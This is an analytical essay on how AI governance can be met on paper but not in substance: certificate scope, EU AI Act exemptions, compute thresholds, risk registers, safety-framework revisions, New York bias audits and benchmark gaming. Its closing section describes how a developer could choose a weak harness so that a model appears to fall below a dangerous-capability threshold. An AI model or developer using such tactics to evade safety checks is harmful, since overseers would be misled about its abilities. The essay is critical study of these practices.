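Under a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, a firm can openly certify just one product or department, and starting small is often sensible. TVS SCS UK, for example, began with its staff assistant. But a firm can mislead customers if it writes "we are ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website and they assume the certificate covers everything it sells.

Suppose the firm that sells credit-scoring software to banks also makes a program that sorts scanned letters. The firm's certificate reads: "The AI management system for the design and development of the LetterSort document classifier at the Leeds office, in accordance with statement of applicability version 2.1."

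A bank that wants to buy the credit score should compare each part of this sentence with its purchase. The certificate names only LetterSort, so it doesn't cover the score. For LetterSort, it covers design and development but not operation or monitoring after the sale. If a team in another city maintains the program, that team's work is outside the scope. The bank should also check that the company on the certificate is the one signing the contract, since a group may have certified only one subsidiary. It can ask for version 2.1 of the statement of applicability to see what the firm left out.

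ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, already addresses misleading advertising. Certificates must state their scope unambiguously, and certification bodies must forbid clients to imply that a certificate covers activities or sites outside that scope. A buyer who sees such a claim can complain to the certification body. The phrase "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is harder to challenge, because it is true of the organisation but does not state the scope, so customers have to guess what the certificate covers.

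### Exemptions under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but Article 6(3) exempts some systems used in these fields from the high-risk rules. To be exempt, a system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions. The Act's preamble gives examples of these conditions.

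| What the system does | Example |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| Improves work that a person has already finished | Polishing the language of a drafted document |
| Finds patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment | Flagging a teacher whose grades depart from their usual pattern |
| Prepares for an assessment | Translating documents for the person who will assess them |

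The provider makes this judgement itself, but it can never claim the exemption for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, reliability or economic situation. Software that ranks job applicants will normally do this, so the EU's rules would cover it even if recruiters gave the ranking little weight. The New York employer's rewritten procedure would therefore not exempt its software under EU law.

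Some cases are harder to judge. A provider might sell a tool that summarises job interviews and describe it as preparation for the recruiter's assessment. If recruiters stop reading the transcripts, a candidate could be rejected because of an omission in the summary. The provider may have classified the tool in good faith, assuming that recruiters would read the transcripts as well as the summaries.

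A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before it sells the system, and give the document to national authorities if they ask. It must also register itself and the system in an EU database, so that authorities know whose assessment to ask for. The European Commission's first draft of the Digital Omnibus would have abolished this registration duty, but it survived. An authority can reassess a system that it thinks a provider has misclassified, and can fine the provider if it did so to get round the rules.

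These duties to document and register apply only when the provider accepts that its system belongs to one of the listed fields. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider could market a general "document assistant" that recruiters then use on CVs, and an outsider would again have no record to examine. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how providers will use the exemption.

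### Numerical thresholds

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument than "substantially assist", but it gives anyone just above it a reason to move just below. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. Suppose a rule costs every firm with 50 or more employees £100,000 a year, and each employee adds £10,000 to profit. A firm that would otherwise employ 55 people gives up £60,000 by stopping at 49, but saves £100,000. A firm that would otherwise employ 65 would give up £160,000, so it grows and pays the £100,000. Firms that would have employed between 50 and 58 people all stop at 49, which leaves a spike at 49 and a gap from 50 to 58. French firms show a similar pattern at 50 employees, where several extra duties under labour law begin.

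A spike in the number of firms just below a size threshold doesn't show whether they really stayed small, split in two or misreported their size. Such bunching is also visible only when there are many firms. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so it would be nearly impossible to detect statistically among them.

California's safety-framework law, SB 53, sets two thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

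SB 53 blocks some obvious ways around its revenue and computing thresholds. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a company can't get under the revenue threshold by moving its model into a small subsidiary. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the count of operations includes later fine-tuning and modifications, so a developer can't avoid the computing threshold by calling a model finished just below it and then continuing to train.

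Legislators wanted to cover models that might contribute to a catastrophe, and they used computing power as a proxy, which a developer can estimate before anyone has tested what the model can do. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, an ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^26 a year later, which is no longer above the limit, and about a third of the limit the year after that.

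California's threshold of 10^26 operations already seems to be going out of date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so it is comparable with California's count. This isn't evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law, since a company has good commercial reasons to train a capable model with less computing power.

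The statement also does not mean that Anthropic falls outside SB 53. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to the forum post points out that the company's strongest models may have used more training compute than the limit. One model above the limit is enough to make a company a frontier developer. However, the duties to publish a framework and to report on new releases concern its frontier models, so a model below the limit can escape them even if it is as capable as an older one above it.

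The EU's threshold for general-purpose models is a tenth of California's. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so a model that used 5 × 10^25 falls below California's limit but above the EU's. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

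Replacing computing power with another measure would not solve the problem. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss tracks a model's ability more closely than a count of operations does, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss any ability a developer added at that stage.

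### The case for leaving firms some discretion

Drafters could close many of these gaps by covering more systems. Wright and colleagues suggest that New York's law should apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. This would put the two employers with the same tool under the same rule.

A broad definition would also burden employers more. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's page on its rules, includes an objection from the hospital group NYU Langone Health. The group received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and said it could not process them without data analytics. It feared that the ten-day notice would delay the hiring of nurses and other urgently needed staff. A broad definition might also cover a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by years of experience,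 and auditing that spreadsheet every year would protect hardly anyone.

Employers may also stop using their tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers had avoided them because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Dropping a tool removes the risk of a biased algorithm, but the people who read the CVs instead may be more biased, and no law requires an audit of them. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination could rise or fall as a result.

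Legislators make the same trade-off when they set a threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's drafters raised the revenue threshold and dropped an independent audit requirement to address opponents' concerns. Smaller developers avoided the expense of complying, but they can still train dangerous models.

Regulators can leave firms some discretion and still require them to disclose their decisions. New York could require an employer that uses a scoring tool but thinks the law doesn't apply to publish a short statement explaining why. The statement would cost far less than an audit, and DCWP could compare it with what recruiters do. Publishing a reason would also make it harder for the employer to change its account later.

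Another option is to cover many systems but require less for each. Illinois's employment law defines AI very broadly. Since January 2026, it has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and required employers to tell staff when they use AI. It doesn't require an annual audit, so covering a harmless tool places a relatively small burden on the employer. The size of that burden depends on what the notice must include. Cunningham and Witt report that the state's draft rules would have required a detailed notice, and that officials had postponed those rules as of June 2026.

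## Policies, risk registers and safety frameworks on paper

Once a firm accepts that a standard covers its system, it has to produce documents. For an AI management system, these include a policy, a risk register, impact assessments, training records and meeting minutes. Each can satisfy an auditor by being complete and up to date, even if it has never affected a decision about the product.

### What the auditor reads

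The AI policy is a short statement that senior management approves. Many firms could sign a commitment to "safe, fair and transparent AI" without changing anything, because it rules nothing out. A more useful policy settles a conflict in advance, for example by letting the head of safety delay a release that sales has already promised to a customer.

An impact assessment can't inform a decision that the firm has already made. Even if compliance software supplied a polished template, an auditor can spot a late assessment by comparing the date of its first draft with the day the firm signed the contract or approved the release. The auditor can also ask what the team changed in the product between the first draft and the last.

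Training records show who completed a course. If all 200 employees clicked through the same half-hour of slides, the record is complete, but an auditor would learn more by asking an engineer whom to call when a model fails a safety test the day before release.

Minutes can be equally uninformative. "The committee noted the report" shows only that the committee received it. Better minutes record any objections and what the committee decided, and the next meeting's minutes record whether anyone carried out the decision. The approval rate is a poor guide to how closely a committee reviews proposals. If it approved all forty systems put to it, it may never have looked closely, or staff may have dropped the weak proposals beforehand.

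The risk register lists what could go wrong, how serious it would be and who is responsible for it. Firms often score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose a score of 15 or more requires the board's approval. A risk with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 4 scores 16. If a manager lowers the likelihood to 3, the score falls to 12 and the release can go ahead without the board's approval. Unless somebody has measured the likelihood, an auditor can't tell which number is right, and the manager may believe the lower one.

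### One risk written in two ways

Suppose a firm sells hospitals software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. The table shows two possible register entries for the same risk. The figures are invented.

| | Empty entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Inaccurate output may affect patients | The software misses collapsed lungs on images from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, so these patients wait longer |
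| Evidence | Likelihood 3, impact 4 | In March, it flagged 94 of 100 known cases from fixed scanners but only 81 of 100 from portable ones |
| Control | Human oversight and regular testing | Monthly test on 100 new known cases from portable scanners |
| When to act | Review every quarter | If it flags fewer than 85, hospitals go back to reading every portable image first |
| Owner | Head of product | Clinical safety lead, who can block a release without the head of product's consent |
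| Last time | No incidents reported | The March result led the safety lead to delay a release by five weeks, and the retrained version flagged 91 |

Both entries are complete, so an auditor who checks only for completeness could accept either. "Human oversight" does little here because the radiologist, who will eventually read every image, will see a case the software missed only on reaching it in the queue, perhaps hours later. "No incidents reported" may mean that the software works well or that nobody looked for missed cases.

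An auditor or buyer can tell the entries apart by asking what result would change the decision, who has the authority to halt the release, and what happened last time. The empty entry lists no result that would change the decision. It names the head of product as owner, but that person may be under pressure to release on time, and an owner who can only "monitor" or "escalate" a risk can't stop it from reaching patients.

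The answer about last time is usually the hardest to fake, because a delayed release leaves traces outside the register, such as messages to customers and changes in the code. But it isn't conclusive, because a new product may have no history, and a firm that wants to avoid delays can set its limit at 50 cases instead of 85 and never trigger it. So the auditor also needs to ask why the firm chose that limit.

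Even firms that take a risk seriously have a reason to keep its entry in the risk register vague. A specific entry records that the firm knew about a particular flaw on a particular date, which would help an injured patient's lawyer much more than a vague entry would.

### What older management standards achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to know whether certified firms cause less harm. The best comparison is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard ISO launched in 1996. It requires an organisation to set up a management system and commit to obeying environmental law, but not to show that its compliance has improved. Critics therefore had good reason to suspect that it produced mostly paperwork.

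Potoski and Prakash found otherwise in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air law, of which 151 held an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. Regulators listed certified facilities as out of compliance in an average of 11.4% of months in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the rest. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which doesn't fit with those two figures, so the raw gap is uncertain.) After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction from joining was much larger, at 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash round to 7%, or about 25 days a year.

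Most of that effect therefore depends on the adjustment for self-selection. Facilities choose whether to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of certification from existing differences between the facilities that seek it and those that don't. Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities joined, then used the result to correct their estimate of compliance. Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, and those always or never in compliance were the least likely.

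If the corrected figure is right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without ISO 14001, far more than the uncertified ones. This is plausible if managers sought certification because they expected trouble, but nobody can observe it directly. The margin of error is also wide, from about 1 to 14 percentage points. And a facility certified late in 2001 counted as certified throughout, although the certificate could have affected its 2000 record only through the work of preparing for it.

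The quality of implementation seems to matter more than the certificate. In facility-level data on ISO 14001, certified sites as a group did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance, and neither did the certified sites that had put little time or money into keeping their systems up to date. Only the sites that implemented the standard thoroughly did better. Self-selection is a problem here too, because a well-run factory may both keep a good management system and pollute less. These results don't contradict Potoski and Prakash, who measured breaches of the law, not pollution. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) did study pollution by US makers of transport equipment, and concluded that encouraging certification might effectively reduce toxic releases at large firms.

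Interviews help explain how a certified firm can have a management system it doesn't use. The management scholar Olivier Boiral interviewed people at organisations certified under ISO's quality and environmental standards. He compared certification to a student's degree, in that some firms crammed for the audit as students do for an exam.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that how fully they complied with the standard depended partly on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. The firms' own capabilities also mattered, so some probably implemented the standard weakly because they were unable to do more.

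In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether US facilities that had promised regulators to police themselves under clean-air law kept that promise. Facilities were more likely to keep it if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Potoski and Prakash. When they looked only at facilities with perfect records, the estimated effect of ISO 14001 fell from 7.7 to 6.5 points, which they take as a sign that certification helps poor performers more. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small compared with the margin of error. ISO 14001 members also usually face an outside auditor, and the managers and regulators Potoski and Prakash interviewed repeatedly said that the audit discouraged shirking.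 A promise to self-police may work less well for firms that have already failed to police themselves.

Potoski and Prakash's data also bear on the fear of keeping candid records. About 25 US states gave firms some legal protection if they found violations through their own audits and promptly disclosed and corrected them, which should make honest self-examination safer. Facilities in those states spent about 6 percentage points more time out of compliance than facilities elsewhere, and they were no more likely to join ISO 14001. The laws may not have caused the poor compliance, since a state with many violations has more reason to pass such a law. But the data give little support to the idea that legal protection by itself makes firms improve.

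### The White House commitments

Frontier developers largely judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. In 2023, 15 AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments negotiated with the White House, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and reporting on safety. Nobody was responsible for monitoring whether the companies kept them.

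Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had met their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator its own documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The lowest average for any commitment, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored nothing. But the scores measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well and kept the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would also have scored nothing.

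Some points were easy to earn. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies without models that generate either met the commitment automatically. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, but Wang and colleagues credited only seven with belonging to one that shared information about risks. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

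The companies had also promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To earn this point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, partly because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process. Other companies may have given their teams the same power without publishing it, but an outsider could not tell those teams from a committee that only gives advice.

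Even researchers with no stake in the result found the commitments hard to score consistently. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about three-quarters. The researchers name ambiguity in the commitments as a core source of disagreement. A company interpreting the same wording can choose the reading that suits it.

The July 2023 version of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the best one available without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

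### Triggers that the developer interprets

Companies' own safety frameworks have similar weaknesses. Suppose a framework promises stronger safeguards if a model gives novices "significant" help towards making a biological weapon. In a trial of a similar but harmless laboratory task, 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 35 of 100 with it. The company can call this significant because success rose by three-quarters, or insignificant because most novices still failed. If it had promised to act on a rise of 10 percentage points or more, this result would require stronger safeguards. The company usually designs the trial too, so it may also be able to influence the numbers.

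California's SB 53 has made this interpretation a legal matter. The law requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

According to The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, this was the first model OpenAI had classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The group argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively or hiding what it can do. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

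OpenAI rejects this reading. It says the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. It concedes that the wording is "ambiguous" and says it tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model.

A model that is very good at hacking but can't work alone for long needs the safeguards on the Midas Project's reading but not on OpenAI's. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule from the start, and the rule makes sense because capability and autonomy together are more dangerous than capability alone. But the company published its clarification with the model that the rule affected, when it already knew which reading would allow the release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI was explaining an old rule or adopting a new one. Amending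 the framework some months earlier would have prevented this doubt.

The case also shows how much a duty to follow a framework depends on how precisely the developer wrote it, because a vague framework exposes the developer to less risk of penalties than a precise one. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general can enforce. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the duty.

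### Anthropic's pause commitment

A developer that finds a commitment too strict can also change it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The original text, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" then.

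On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

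The argument about competitors has some force. If a careful developer stops while three careless ones carry on, the dangerous model still arrives, perhaps a little later, and the careful developer has less money and influence to make it safer. But it would also excuse almost any developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals, and most probably do. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so people who relied on the promise could reasonably have assumed that the company had taken competition into account.

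The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely see the change as a broken commitment. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. But Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons, so nobody who read the new policy would think the old pledge still applied. That differs from keeping the pledge in the text and reinterpreting it until it required nothing.

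There is also a more general case for letting firms revise their frameworks. Developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone knew how to test for many of the abilities mentioned in them, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong. Anthropic (2026) says it learned a lot from more than two years of using its policy, including about the policy's shortcomings. A company that could never revise its framework would also have a reason to promise very little.

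Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on disclosure than the old version. It includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and a procedure for external review. The evaluator METR has since reviewed some of the company's work. An appendix sets out commitments that relate to what competitors do. These measures can give outsiders more information about the risks, but they don't oblige the company to stop if the risks are high.

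Frequent revision makes it harder to hold a company to any one version. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and May 2026, bringing the total to eight in under three years. It provides marked-up comparisons for all three, so readers can see what changed. SB 53 lets a developer make material changes to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So although the law forbids a developer to ignore its framework, a developer that wants to release a model can weaken the framework first.

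One remedy would be to delay any change that loosens a framework. A developer could raise a threshold that had proved too strict, but the old threshold would still apply to models already in training. Developers could then learn from experience but would be much less tempted to rewrite a rule just as it starts to constrain them. However, the delay would sometimes hold up a safe model because of a rule that everyone agreed was mistaken.

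A delay would bind only the companies that adopted it, so it would not address Anthropic's point about competitors. A law that sets the same minimum for every large developer would address it better, at least where the law applies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the law to go further. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might help prevent a catastrophe, but might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

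## Tests and statistics that say less than they seem to

A test result depends on which data, comparison groups, metric, pass mark and version of the system someone chooses, and on which runs they publish. A firm may be able to defend each of these choices and still publish a misleading score. Yet a test result looks harder to game than a policy or a risk register, because the number seems to come straight from the system.

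The best evidence comes from New York City's hiring law, although many employers decided it did not cover them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues analysed all the bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports, with a separate audit for each tool and type of job.

### Impact ratios

The law's central statistic is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the US rule of thumb, though it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

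Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This figure isn't comparable with the nine low ratios out of 386 in Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, because it counts audits rather than ratios. An audit may report ratios for both sexes, several ethnic groups and every combination of the two. If it reports 20 ratios, and each independently has a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 46%. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially for a small group. If only 10 people from a group apply and the software selects three instead of four, their ratio against a group with a 50% selection rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

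The choice of groups also affects the result. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them. New York doesn't require comparisons by age or disability, and almost no auditor went beyond the required groups.

Auditors could interpret even the simple impact ratio formula in different ways. Dividing by the highest selection rate can't produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained such a ratio because the auditor had divided by the rate of a group that was not the most selected. This can hide a low ratio. Suppose the software selects 50% of group A, 45% of group B and 38% of group C. Measured against A, group C has a ratio of 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold often used to flag possible bias. If the auditor rules out A as the comparison because it is very small, C's ratio against B is 0.84 and is no longer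 flagged.

One audit with ratios above 1 seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of applicants when it chose the comparison group. That is defensible, since a tiny group's selection rate depends heavily on luck. The other audits with such ratios came from DCI Consulting Group, which described the method of combining data that sometimes produced them.

The law's metric can also miss the decision that matters to applicants. For software that scores people instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33. The auditor has followed the rules and reported an accurate ratio, but for a different cutoff from the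 one the employer used.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to leave them out of the ratios and state how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how high or low each ratio could be if all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to the same group. Suppose 50 people of unknown sex also applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women. The table follows their method and holds the men's selection rate at 50%.

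| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audits | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |
| Half women, all of those women rejected | 40 of 125 | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of those women selected | 65 of 125 | 1.04 |

The assumption that all 50 are women is only for illustration, and Gerchick and colleagues say it is unlikely to hold in practice. Under it, 70% of the ratios they checked could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, as in the last two rows. They doubt that the mix would be the same, so neither figure is a best estimate.

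An auditor can narrow the range without learning anyone's sex, because the software has produced a result for every applicant. If the software selected 20 of the 50 applicants of unknown sex, and the men's rate is again held at 50%, the women's ratio must lie between about 0.62 and 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate for people of unknown race or sex, which New York doesn't require.

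### Whose data the auditor used

Auditors in New York normally use "historical data", meaning records of how the software treated real applicants. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, they may use "test data", which can be any other data. Of the 44 reports, 75% were based on historical data and 16% on test data. For the rest, it was unclear which kind was used.

Some of the test data had little to do with the software. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough of them every group's ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. An employer with a new tool has no records yet, but the auditor could at least test the tool itself by running realistic applications through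 it.

Historical data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers have equal numbers of male and female applicants. Nine select half the men and half the women, while the tenth sets a different cut-off and selects half the men but only a fifth of the women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, so the tenth employer can publish a ratio of 0.94 even though its own ratio is 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained.

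They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. For example, audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. DCI Consulting Group carried out all the audits with duplicates, and all but one concerned tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data across employers may well explain the duplicates, in which case the employers followed the rules. But an applicant to JetBlue would reasonably expect its audit to show how the software treats JetBlue applicants.

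Repeating an audit every year doesn't necessarily produce new evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. The reports rarely gave the tool's version number, so when a ratio changed, a reader couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool.

Summarizing the numbers as a verdict hides these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool in any respect. That may reflect lenient standards, but employers with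 bad results may also have kept them private.

### Testing one model and releasing another

A good test can mislead if the firm sells something other than what it tested. Carmakers faced this temptation long before AI developers, most famously at Volkswagen. In AI, the best-documented cases come from public leaderboards, which rank models mainly by ability. A risk standard that relies on developers' test results has the same weaknesses.

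On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high Arena score of 1417. That score came from a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation.

Meta had partly disclosed this. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and the entry's name on the Arena ended in "Experimental". Despite its title, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from the German technology site heise, points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The Arena added the public version to the leaderboard and changed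 its policy. AI News reported that this unmodified version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o.

Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on the Arena. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to know, but he was openly critical of the company and was leaving to found a start-up.

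### Choosing the best of many entries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. A developer could compare its variants' scores and publish only the best.

Entering several variants of a model and reporting only the best score can help a developer in two ways. The developer may find a variant that visitors prefer, or may pick one that scored well by chance. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical models, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked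 between the two.

Arena replied that the margins of error for those scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that can keep its highest score benefits from noise. Arena's stronger argument is that the benefit is small and temporary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score is 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, it will be only about 2 points too high after 27,000 more.

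Singh and colleagues' estimate of the gain is hard to use because they give inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. The Arena objected that the simulation behind their original estimate depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which builds competing models, and the Arena was defending its own leaderboard.

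More votes remove the luck, but the developer has still chosen the variant that the Arena's visitors liked best. The Arena considers this useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That seems right for a chatbot meant to please the kind of people who vote. It is less reassuring for a buyer who wants accurate medical information from the model, since visitors may prefer a friendly, confident answer that is wrong.

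The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues argue that only some developers knew they could test many variants, while the Arena says that any developer could do so and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison objected that this hides how many attempts a developer needed, which is useful information about the developer.

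### The software around the model

A firm can also test the exact model it sells and get very different scores depending on the software around it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar games and work out how to win them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had run Astra with two "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and memory.

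Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored only 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness. That harness is deliberately basic and identical for all models, so Astra had to choose what to write down for later. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with OpenAI's harness also cost less, $18,817 instead of $26,098. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning setting was off.

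Both of Astra's scores are genuine, and the higher one may be closer to what customers get if their software also preserves the model's reasoning. But a widely repeated comparison was misleading because it set that higher score against the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's results on launch day and said it would keep publishing the two side by side.

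A developer that wants to impress customers benefits from the harness that gets the most out of its model, but in a risk assessment it may want to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and then a weak harness helps. Suppose skill at these games were the dangerous ability, and a safety framework required extra safeguards for scores above 80%. Astra would fall below that limit with the standard harness and above it with OpenAI's.

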